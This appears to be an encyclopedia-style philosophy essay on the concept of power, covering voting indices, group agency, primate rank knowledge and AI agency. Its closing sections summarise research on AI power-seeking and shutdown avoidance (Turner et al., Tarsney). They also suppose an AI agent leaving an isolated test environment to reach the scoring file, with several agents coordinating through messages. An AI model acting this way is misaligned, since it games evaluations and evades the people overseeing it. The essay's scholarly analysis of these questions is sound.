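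Barry came to disagree with Dowding about this example. In *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, Barry (2003) argues that capitalists collectively have power over governments, and that denying this requires an arbitrary limit on the concept of power. This is compatible with many individual capitalists being lucky. Together, the hundreds of mobile businesses have power over the tax rate, but the one that cannot leave adds nothing to that power.

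Lukes still holds the larger claim. He thinks that what Dowding calls luck is likely to be power, which may work through inaction and in ways that nobody considers. Lukes and Haglund even doubt that power is connected to what its holder wants. They point out that a judge's personal wants are supposed to be irrelevant when he sentences a defendant.

Even a judge bound by duty needs the capacity to favour outcomes. If he came to favour a lighter sentence, for good reasons or bad ones, he could usually impose it. His duty tells him how to use that power, and he has to be able to favour one sentence over another in order to follow that duty or betray it. If the law allowed only one valid sentence in each case, he would have no power over the sentence, just as a customer-service worker whose screen has no refund button has no power to give refunds.

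### Is privilege a kind of power?

Abizadeh thinks that much of what people call privilege is really structural power. Busch-Jensen disagrees, and cites middle-aged white men whom employers prefer in hiring and promotion. Such a man can't undo his age, sex or ethnicity, and may not know whether they have helped him. Busch-Jensen concludes that the man can be as powerless over the bias as anyone else. An advantage that a person can't use at will does not necessarily give him power.

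One part of this argument does not support its conclusion, because an agent can have power without being able to give it up. John Stuart Mill could not give up his legal authority over his wife either, but he still had it. Whether he had power depends on whether he could get his way if he wanted to.

The other part depends on what the privilege does. Suppose a hiring panel marks every male candidate up by ten points. A man who would rather have a fair contest gets the ten points anyway, so by Abizadeh's test he merely benefits from the bias. But suppose he has the job, and his colleagues unthinkingly fit in with his preferences. They meet early while he likes early meetings, and switch to late ones when he starts to prefer those. He has never asked for this or noticed it. By the same test, he has power over when his colleagues meet.

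To prove that a privilege is power, Abizadeh needs evidence that other people's behaviour follows what the privileged person wants, not just that it benefits him. Busch-Jensen has to explain why the man with the obliging colleagues lacks power even though he always gets his way. Busch-Jensen's definition excludes him because he doesn't see the timing of meetings as something he could change. But that requirement came from the idea that what an agent wants must be able to affect what happens, and this man's wants already do.

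Even the ten points give the man some power, though not over the bias. Suppose he has a 30 per cent chance of getting the job if he applies, an equally qualified woman has a 15 per cent chance if she applies, and neither has any chance otherwise. By Barry's measure of decisiveness, he has twice as much power to get the job as she does, and he exercises it by applying.

Busch-Jensen worries about blaming the wrong people. Abizadeh replies to a similar worry, that we can blame people only for what they choose. We resent a friend who regularly forgets a special occasion, or who enjoys someone else's pain, although neither is a choice. He thinks we can hold people responsible for attitudes that respond to their own judgement. A man who wants everyone to fit in with him could reconsider that wish, so we can reasonably criticise him for it, even if the state would be wrong to punish him. Abizadeh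 suspects that it is inappropriate to blame someone like the immobile businessman, who merely shares the preferences of people with influence. We might still ask him to help change the arrangement.

He also denies that structural power has to be unequal. If everyone follows a norm of giving up their seat to anyone in physical difficulty, each of us has the power to get a seat when we need one without asking. But by his own test, we have this power only if we can refuse the seat, because an old man whom other passengers push into a seat against his will has not elicited anything.

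### What a voting index measures

The sister with 2 per cent of the company's shares also owes her importance to her position. Her brother and his partner hold 49 votes each, and a motion needs 51 of the 100 votes to pass. Most of the indices that social scientists use to measure voting power leave out everything about the voters except their votes.

The best-known one is the Banzhaf index, which the American jurist John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s. We list every combination of voters that could pass a motion and identify the *critical* voters in each. A voter is critical if the motion would fail when that voter changed sides.

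| Voters in favour | Votes | Critical voters |
|---|---|---|
| Brother and partner | 98 | Both |
| Brother and sister | 51 | Both |
| Partner and sister | 51 | Both |
| All three | 100 | None |

Each of the three voters is critical in two winning combinations. That makes six critical positions, so each voter scores 2/6, or one third.

*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover 2003) explains that an earlier measure, which L. S. Penrose published in 1946, also gives the absolute amount of a voter's power. If she is on the winning side in a proportion *r* of all possible votes, her power is 2*r* − 1. Three people can vote yes or no in eight ways, and the sister loses only in the two where both men oppose her. So *r* is 6/8, and her power is one half.

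The formula separates influence from luck. If the men held 60 and 38 votes, the sister's vote would never matter, but she would still be on the winning side half the time. Her power would be 2 × ½ − 1, or zero. Luxembourg was in this position in the European Community's Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972. It had one vote, and a motion needed 12. Every other country had an even number of votes, so the others could never reach exactly 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered.

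Penrose's measure can also be used to price the sister's vote. Suppose an investor will gain £1 million if the merger passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and doesn't know how anyone will vote. Felsenthal and Machover show that he should pay any price for her vote below her power multiplied by £1 million, which is £500,000. It makes no difference to him whether she has ever read the company's letters. But he is buying the vote to cast it himself, which suggests that the measure gives the value of her position to someone who will use it.

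Felsenthal and Machover think the index is for measuring *a priori* voting power, the part of a voter's power that comes from the rules alone. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law. To isolate the effect of the rules, they treat all possible votes as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin. A coin that decided how to cast the sister's 2 per cent would therefore also score one third. They distinguish this from actual voting power, which also depends on things like bargaining skill and what the voters want. Leaving out the sister's mind is therefore not a flaw in the index, but it would be a mistake to infer from her score that she has a third of the power.

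Whether the sister has any power if she never notices that the men have split depends on which idea of voting power we use. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish two. *I-power* is influence over whether a motion passes, which is what Penrose and Banzhaf were measuring. *P-power* is the share a voter can expect of a prize that the winners divide among themselves. The economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had this in mind when they proposed a rival index in 1954. Their index also gives the sister one third, since any two of the three can win.

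Influence requires very little of her. A voter who cares only about the motion can vote for what she favours without knowing the rules or what the others intend. Suppose the sister assumes that the men agree, but votes no because she dislikes the merger. To her surprise, her vote stops it. This differs from the thief's lucky guess because she would vote no whenever she disliked a motion, and her preference would decide the outcome whenever the men were split, even if she didn't know it.

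Getting a share of the prize requires much more. The sister would have to see that each man needs her, and offer her vote to the higher bidder before the meeting. If she hasn't noticed the split, she will give away a vote she could have sold. She would also have to make a binding agreement, which is why Felsenthal and Machover say that P-power cannot exist where voting is secret and nobody can check that she kept her word. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that anyone can make the idea of P-power fully consistent. But if the idea does make sense, P-power requires both recognition and commitment, unlike influence.

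The sister who throws the papers away and stays at home is worse off than the one who votes in ignorance. The indices don't cover her case because they assume that everybody votes. If the company counts only votes in favour, the merger gets 49 and fails, which saves her money. But it would have failed even if she had wanted it to pass, so she benefits from the rule without controlling the result. If the rules instead let the chairman cast any unused votes, and her brother is the chairman, the merger passes with 51. Under either rule, her wishes make no difference unless something brings her to the meeting.

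Her preferences could make a difference even if she did not attend the vote. Suppose that her father, who knew her habits, left the shares in the care of an accountant with instructions to vote as she would want. The accountant notices the split, sees that the merger would ruin her and votes no. If he would have voted yes had she cared more about her brother's success than her money, she has elicitory power over a merger she has never heard of. But if he votes for whatever he thinks is good for her, even when he knows that she would hate it, he has the power over the merger.

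## Do groups, animals and AI systems have the capacities?

The sister and her accountant stop the merger together. She supplies only the preference, and he does the rest. Large organisations divide the work in a similar way. At a car company, an engineer may notice that a brake part wears out too soon, an accountant may estimate the cost of a recall, and the directors may order the recall. Nobody does all of this alone, so it isn't obvious whether the power to recall the cars belongs to the directors or to the company.

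### Groups with a view of their own

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set the same conditions for agency in a company as in a person. An agent must have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the ability to act on both. A car company can meet these conditions without having a mind apart from its members' minds. Its test reports represent how well its cars' brakes work, its policies and targets set goals for the staff, and the staff act on both.

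The company also needs views consistent enough to act on, and voting does not guarantee them. Suppose the brother, the partner and the sister are thinking of opening a shop in France. They agree that they should open it only if French customers want what they sell (p) and the company can afford the shop (q). Any two of them make a majority.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother | Yes | Yes | Yes |
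| Partner | Yes | No | No |
| Sister | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three voters has consistent views, but the company does not, because majorities voted that French customers want the product, that the company can afford the shop, and that these two claims are not both true. A manager could cite the minutes as a reason to open the shop or as a reason not to.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting rules have the same problem. No procedure can always give a group complete and consistent views if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members, gives every member equal weight, and settles each proposition by the same rule from the members' opinions on that proposition alone. The company could drop the last condition by voting only on p and q and inferring the rest, but it would then open the shop although two of its three owners think it shouldn't.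 Nobody could discover the company's view by asking the owners whether to open the shop, which is a reason to call it the company's own view.

A company with inconsistent views keeps some of its power. It can still vote to open the shop, and so open it, much as the changeable mayor could order any single step of her tram line. It will have more trouble with a five-year budget, because that depends on reasoning from some of its views to others.

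Information can also get lost between members. Suppose the engineer's report on the brakes sits unread in a file. The company has a record of the fault, but the directors make their decisions without it. If they would have seen the report just by asking for the month's test results, the company had the power to prevent the crashes and did not use it. Suppose instead that managers sack any engineer who reports a fault, so no such report would reach the directors even if they asked. The company has then made itself unable to respond to the fault, and we can blame the people who run it for that.

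### People who have never organised

Groups such as men, property owners and the people in a crowd have no procedure for forming a common view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) discusses whether such groups can dominate anyone, which roughly means having a kind of unchecked and unjust power over others. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Pettit and Lovett, hold that only agents can dominate. Dowding saw a difficulty for them, because whatever a person wants to do, some other people could stop her if they joined forces. If merely possible coalitions could dominate, everyone would always be dominated, and complaining about it would be pointless.

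List and Pettit argue that a coalition must be organised to be an agent. The students in a lecture could drive the professor out if they all tried, and they may all despise him, but they are separate agents until they agree to act. They would be a group agent if they had agreed to drive him out the next time he set an unexpected test.

Thomas Simpson objected that protesters can check a government without being organised to this degree. Lovett answers that some people form a "latent team" because their situation already coordinates them, or soon will. The encyclopedia's example is a homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant hoping to use the toilet. The diners may never have met, but each can expect the others and the staff to help throw him out. A student who rushed at the professor could not expect such help.

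Even if the diners and the students feel equal hostility, a diner who wants the man gone can therefore appreciate that a complaint would work now, while a student who wants the professor gone has no reason to think that rushing at him would achieve this. This supports Lovett's view that the diners have power before anyone complains.

Men in a patriarchal society are not a group agent, because they have no shared plan and no means of adopting one. Some groups of men will be latent teams, but men as a whole cannot decide anything, so there is no outcome they would bring about as a group if the group favoured it. An individual man may still have power over women because of what law and custom allow him to do, even if he rejects both, as Mill did.

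The same is true of property owners. Nineteenth-century labour reformers in the United States complained that a worker without land or tools had to find a master, although no particular master could make her work for him. Some philosophers conclude that the property system itself dominates her. Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan similarly argue that social systems can dominate people by denying them equal standing. White people in the American South, for example, maintained racial segregation as they went about their lives as parents, teachers and salesmen, without needing mass coordination.

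Gädeke and Hasan may be right about domination, but segregation still did not have agent power, because it could not come to favour anything other than segregation. Barry's claim that capitalists collectively have power over governments can also be true without "capital" being a further agent. It requires only that many owners would each move their money if taxes rose. If those owners formed a federation that could call a lockout, the federation would be a further agent with power.

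### What monkeys know about rank

Many monkeys live in groups where an animal's rank affects what it can get. To use rank, a monkey needs to know how the others rank against each other as well as against itself.

*Hierarchical Classification by Rank and Kinship in Baboons*, by Bergman, Beehner and colleagues, tested whether baboons classify one another by both rank and family. The researchers studied a group of more than 80 baboons in Botswana, according to Scientific American's 2003 article *Baboons Recognize Complex Relationships*. They played edited calls through hidden loudspeakers so that a low-ranking female seemed to be dominating a higher-ranking one. The listeners responded more strongly when the two females came from different families than when they came from the same one.

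Borgeaud, van de Waal and Bshary (2013), in *Third-Party Ranks Knowledge in Wild Vervet Monkeys (Chlorocebus aethiops pygerythrus)*, adapted the method for three groups of vervet monkeys in South Africa. They waited until a female was resting or feeding and the two females whose calls they planned to use were out of her sight. Then they played two aggressive calls from one of these females, followed by a distress call from the other, through a loudspeaker hidden about 15 metres away. Each listener heard two such quarrels at least a day apart. In one, the attacker ranked above the victim, and in the other she ranked below. The top-ranking female, for instance, heard number 3 attack number 5, and number 6 attack number 4.

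The 16 listeners looked towards the loudspeaker for an average of 2.61 seconds after an ordinary quarrel and 4.25 seconds after a reversal (p = 0.039). The sample is small, and three of the females looked longer after the ordinary quarrel. Two results count against a simpler explanation, that monkeys pay more attention to distress calls from high-ranking females because they rarely hear them. The listeners did not look longer when the victim ranked higher, and those three females had also heard high-ranking victims in the reversals, so they should have looked longer after the reversals if rank explained the difference.

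What the baboons know about rank within a family is less clear. They did not respond significantly more to a rank reversal between relatives than to an ordinary quarrel. Bergman and colleagues thought this showed that baboons group one another into families and rank the families. Derek Penn and colleagues thought the same data counted against such a grouping. Borgeaud and colleagues add a third possibility, that baboons don't keep track of rank among relatives.

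These experiments establish only part of recognition. A monkey that looks longer at a reversal has noticed that something is out of order. Recognition in the sense that matters for power also requires the monkey to notice that the circumstance affects its own goals, and a long look might express only surprise. The experiments do not test evaluation or appreciation, because the monkeys had nothing to gain or lose by what they did next.

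Borgeaud and colleagues mention an observation that a chimpanzee under attack exaggerates its screams if another chimpanzee that outranks the attacker is present. It seems to see that screaming could help then, which is what appreciation requires. It may only have learned from experience that loud screams work when a higher-ranking chimpanzee is there. But the chimpanzee that learned to press a computer key for food also gained power over its food by learning from experience.

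None of this shows that monkeys or apes can commit themselves in advance, since an animal can scream for help without a plan. Vervets form coalitions that depend on who has recently groomed whom, but a monkey could return a favour without either animal having planned the exchange. We would have better evidence of commitment if a monkey or ape spent months grooming an ally to gain its help against a particular rival, and ignored easier rewards in the meantime.

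### Whether a machine can have aims

In some workplaces, an algorithm now sets each worker's workload and cuts the hours of those who fall behind, or dismisses them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions these "algorithm-bosses" as a possible case of a master who is not a person. The workers are clearly subject to somebody's power, but that power might belong to the algorithm or only to the company.

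Some writers on AI use "power" in a sense that leaves open whether AI systems have these capacities. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows Joseph Carlsmith in using it roughly for things, such as money or useful technology, that help many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. This suits Bales's purpose of asking what would happen to people if AI systems acquired a great deal of power. However, defining an agent's power this way would be an instance of the vehicle fallacy. A program with a bank account would have power in proportion to the balance, even if it could do nothing with the money.

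Bales also discusses why AI systems might use such resources, assuming that they have goals. One objection, which draws on the philosopher John Haugeland, is that nothing can have goals unless it can "give a damn", which requires a body and a place in a social world. If AI systems cannot have these, they have no goals and favour no outcomes, which would exclude them from every kind of power, including elicitory power.

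Bales thinks the objection has some weight but is not decisive, for two reasons. Engineers might one day build machines that give a damn, and a machine may be able to have goals in the relevant sense without giving a damn. The second reason is stronger where power is concerned, because when we ask whether an agent has power over an outcome, we are asking whether the outcome would follow what the agent favoured. A chess program that aims to capture a queen will try another route if its opponent blocks the first, whether or not it minds losing.

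A better reason to deny that the algorithm-boss has power is that the company sets its target. If the company replaces "more parcels per hour" with "fewer injuries", the algorithm will treat the workers quite differently. The workers' conditions therefore depend on what the company wants, and the algorithm may have no way to change its own target.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternative possibilities and control its resulting actions. This test could apply to companies as well as machines. It does not require the system to be unpredictable or its algorithms to be indeterministic, so a machine could pass even if an engineer could in principle trace every step of its choice. Similarly, a theory of power need not wait for physicists to settle whether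 determinism is true.

The test gives a single result, but a system can have some of the capacities that power might require without having others. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes five dimensions of agency, and a system may score high on some and low on others.

| Dimension | What a system needs at a minimum | What a higher level adds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | There are states that it aims for in many situations and keeps up when something disturbs them. | It works out which action to take from what each action would lead to and how valuable that would be. |
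| Autonomy | It can start to act without anyone prompting it. | It relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and can develop new goals. |
| Efficacy | It controls a real or virtual environment, perhaps under human supervision. | It acts on the physical world without human help or monitoring. |
| Planning | It has learned that some outcomes are worth having for what they lead to. | It makes coherent plans over long periods. |
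| Intentionality | It acts for reasons. Having beliefs and being able to reflect on its reasons would be enough. | Dung does not distinguish a further level. |

The higher level of goal-directedness comes closest to evaluation. Habit is below it: the system has learned that an action is worth taking but does not represent the result that makes it so. Suppose a warehouse robot has learned to open a gate because parcels used to arrive behind it. If the robot now needs to keep the parcels out, it will keep opening the gate until it has learned otherwise. A robot that represents what opening the gate does can stop at once. The second robot has more power over where the parcels go, because what happens to them depends on its goal.

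Efficacy, by contrast, does not seem necessary for power. By Dung's measure, a person who can move only her eyes is less of an agent, and a system whose every output needs a human to act on it has no efficacy at all. But the paralysed godfather had power without moving, and a minister mostly produces words that other people act on. A program that only writes text could have a great deal of power if people reliably followed its instructions.

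Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, call the view that agency is an individual property of an AI model "incoherent". Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and that whether a thing counts as an agent may vary with the observer and the setting. In one experiment they cite, some people found a chatbot agent-like and others did not. They also warn that companies have a motive to call their products agents, because they can then blame the products when something goes wrong.

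This is a useful warning, and the workers would be right to reject "the algorithm decided" as the company's excuse. The theory also partly explains some powers, since a minister could not order anything if nobody treated her as a minister. But it cannot be the whole explanation. A burglar who has the combination can open a safe however his neighbours regard him, and a stone idol has no preferences about the harvest even if a whole town consults it. Attributing agency is also something agents do, so if a person were an agent only because others treated her as one, we would still have to explain what made those others agents.

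### Measuring the power of a perfect agent

The most influential attempt to measure an artificial agent's power passes over these questions by supposing that the agent always does what is best for its goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, represent the world as a set of states that an agent moves between by acting. A goal is a reward function R, which assigns a number to each state. Their measure of the agent's power in a state s is:

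POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V∗(R, s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step the agent has to wait. V∗ is the total reward, after this reduction, that the agent would collect from s onwards if it acted as well as possible. We subtract R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for already being in s. E is the average over many possible goals, and the factor in front turns the total into a reward per step.

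Suppose every state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. A robot that has shut down for good stays in one state, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. A robot that can either stay where it is or move next door and stay there will choose the state with the higher reward, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three states to choose from, its POWER is 3/4. Turner and colleagues proved that in many such worlds, for most goals, the best strategy is to keep one's options open, and in particular to avoid shutdown. They add that real systems rarely act optimally.

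V∗ is what the agent gets from the best course of action for each goal, so the measure assumes that the agent can recognise every opportunity and evaluate every result without error. If the thief is in front of the safe and his goal is to open it, the best course is to dial 417, and V∗ is calculated as if he does. His POWER is therefore the same whether or not he knows the combination, so it corresponds to non-epistemic ability.

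Turner and colleagues notice this problem. They observe that some course of action would lead you to pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. In an appendix, they replace the best possible course of action with, informally, the best one the agent knows about.

They describe a world in which the agent first goes left or right. If it goes left, it can easily reach either of two final states. If it goes right, there are three final states, but an astronomical number of actions lead to one and only a single action leads to each of the others. With random rewards as before, a perfect agent has a POWER of 3/4 if it goes right and 2/3 if it goes left. An agent that has not discovered the two rare actions has 1/2 on the right and still 2/3 on the left. So going right gives an agent more power than going left only if it knows both rare actions.

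The revised measure accounts for ignorance but not for weakness of will. The frightened sister knows that voting no is the best way to save her money, so she would score as highly as a braver sister. To account for her fear, we would have to use the course of action she would actually follow. Averaging over goals causes another problem in both versions, because it gives the devoted sister credit for what she could do if she wanted to oppose her brother, although she could never want that.

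### Comparing positions without a score

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares how much power an agent would have in different positions, without giving each position a number. Each position lets the agent choose between certain *lotteries*, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Roughly, one position gives more power than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

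We can make "wider" precise in several ways. Suppose a mayor can end up with a tram, a hospital or a park. The last column of the table shows how an agent would choose between two positions if all we knew about its goals was that it prefers at least one outcome to another.

| Relation | When the first position gives more power | Example | Which position the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery that the second offers, and others. | First: choose any of the three. Second: choose the tram or the hospital. | More likely the first |
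| Interiority | Starting from any lottery that the second offers, it also lets the agent shift the probabilities a little in every direction. | First: choose any of the three. Second: choose one, which then has a probability of 2/3, while the others have 1/6 each. | The first, with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once we swap some outcomes for others. | First: choose the tram or the hospital. Second: get the park for certain. | At least as likely the first |
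| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once we swap some outcomes for others. | First: choose the tram, the hospital, or an even chance of the tram or the park. Second: get a 10 per cent chance of the tram, 30 of the hospital and 60 of the park. | More likely the first |

These relations can account for an agent's ignorance. If we treat a blind guess at the safe's combination as chance, the thief can give himself at most a 1 in 1,000 probability of opening it. Once he learns the combination, he can choose any probability up to certainty, so his power has grown by inclusion. Tarsney points out that free information never shrinks an agent's set of lotteries, since the agent can always ignore it.

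The relations still require near-perfect evaluation and an unfailing will, because Tarsney supposes that the agent picks the lottery that best serves its goals and is certain that it will keep doing so. The definition also counts options that the agent has never thought of. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. By this definition, each of them has absolute power over the toppings, even a woman who would love anchovies but never mentions them because she wrongly assumes that the others would object.

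Tarsney also proves that no such relation can both rank every pair of positions and predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose the mayor can either rule out one of the three projects and leave the other two equally likely, or give one project a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. Which position serves her better depends on what she wants. If she likes two projects and hates the third, ruling out the third guarantees her one she likes, while the other position gives her a 4/5 chance. If she likes just one, the first position gives her a 1/2 chance of getting it and the second gives her 3/5. Russell had the same difficulty with his two artists, and more exact mathematics does not remove it.

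### Choosing the means to someone else's goal

These theories leave open where an agent's goals come from. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list the capacities of a developed agent, including representing the behaviours open to it, assigning them expected values, and planning. They observe that humans still set most of the final goals of AI systems, which can choose only sub-goals and means. In a driverless taxi, for example, the passenger chooses the destination and the car works out the route. We could say that the passenger has power over where the journey ends, while the car has some power over which streets it takes.

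A system can learn to judge for itself how to reach a goal that people have set. Chai and Railton give the example of AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself, and developed a complex model for evaluating the game that let it make entirely new moves.

AlphaZero's success at chess is evidence of evaluation and appreciation. To choose a good move, it had to judge which available move would most help it win from the current position. A beginner starts with the same pieces but can do far less with them. But AlphaZero's developers set the goal of winning, so its success does not show that it had goals of its own. It is also weak evidence of commitment, because a program could play well by working out each move from scratch.

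Chess is weaker evidence about recognition, because its rules fix in advance which moves a player may make. Suppose instead that an AI agent is taking a test on a computer its developers believe is isolated, and it finds a way to reach the file that explains the scoring. Nobody offered it this option, so to take it, the agent has to notice that a file outside the test is relevant to its goal and that it can reach that file.

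Suppose that reaching the file takes several agents, and that they can leave messages for one another. If each can expect the others to join in, then together, like the diners in the restaurant, they have a power that none of them has alone. They would be a group agent only if they also had a way to agree on a common plan.
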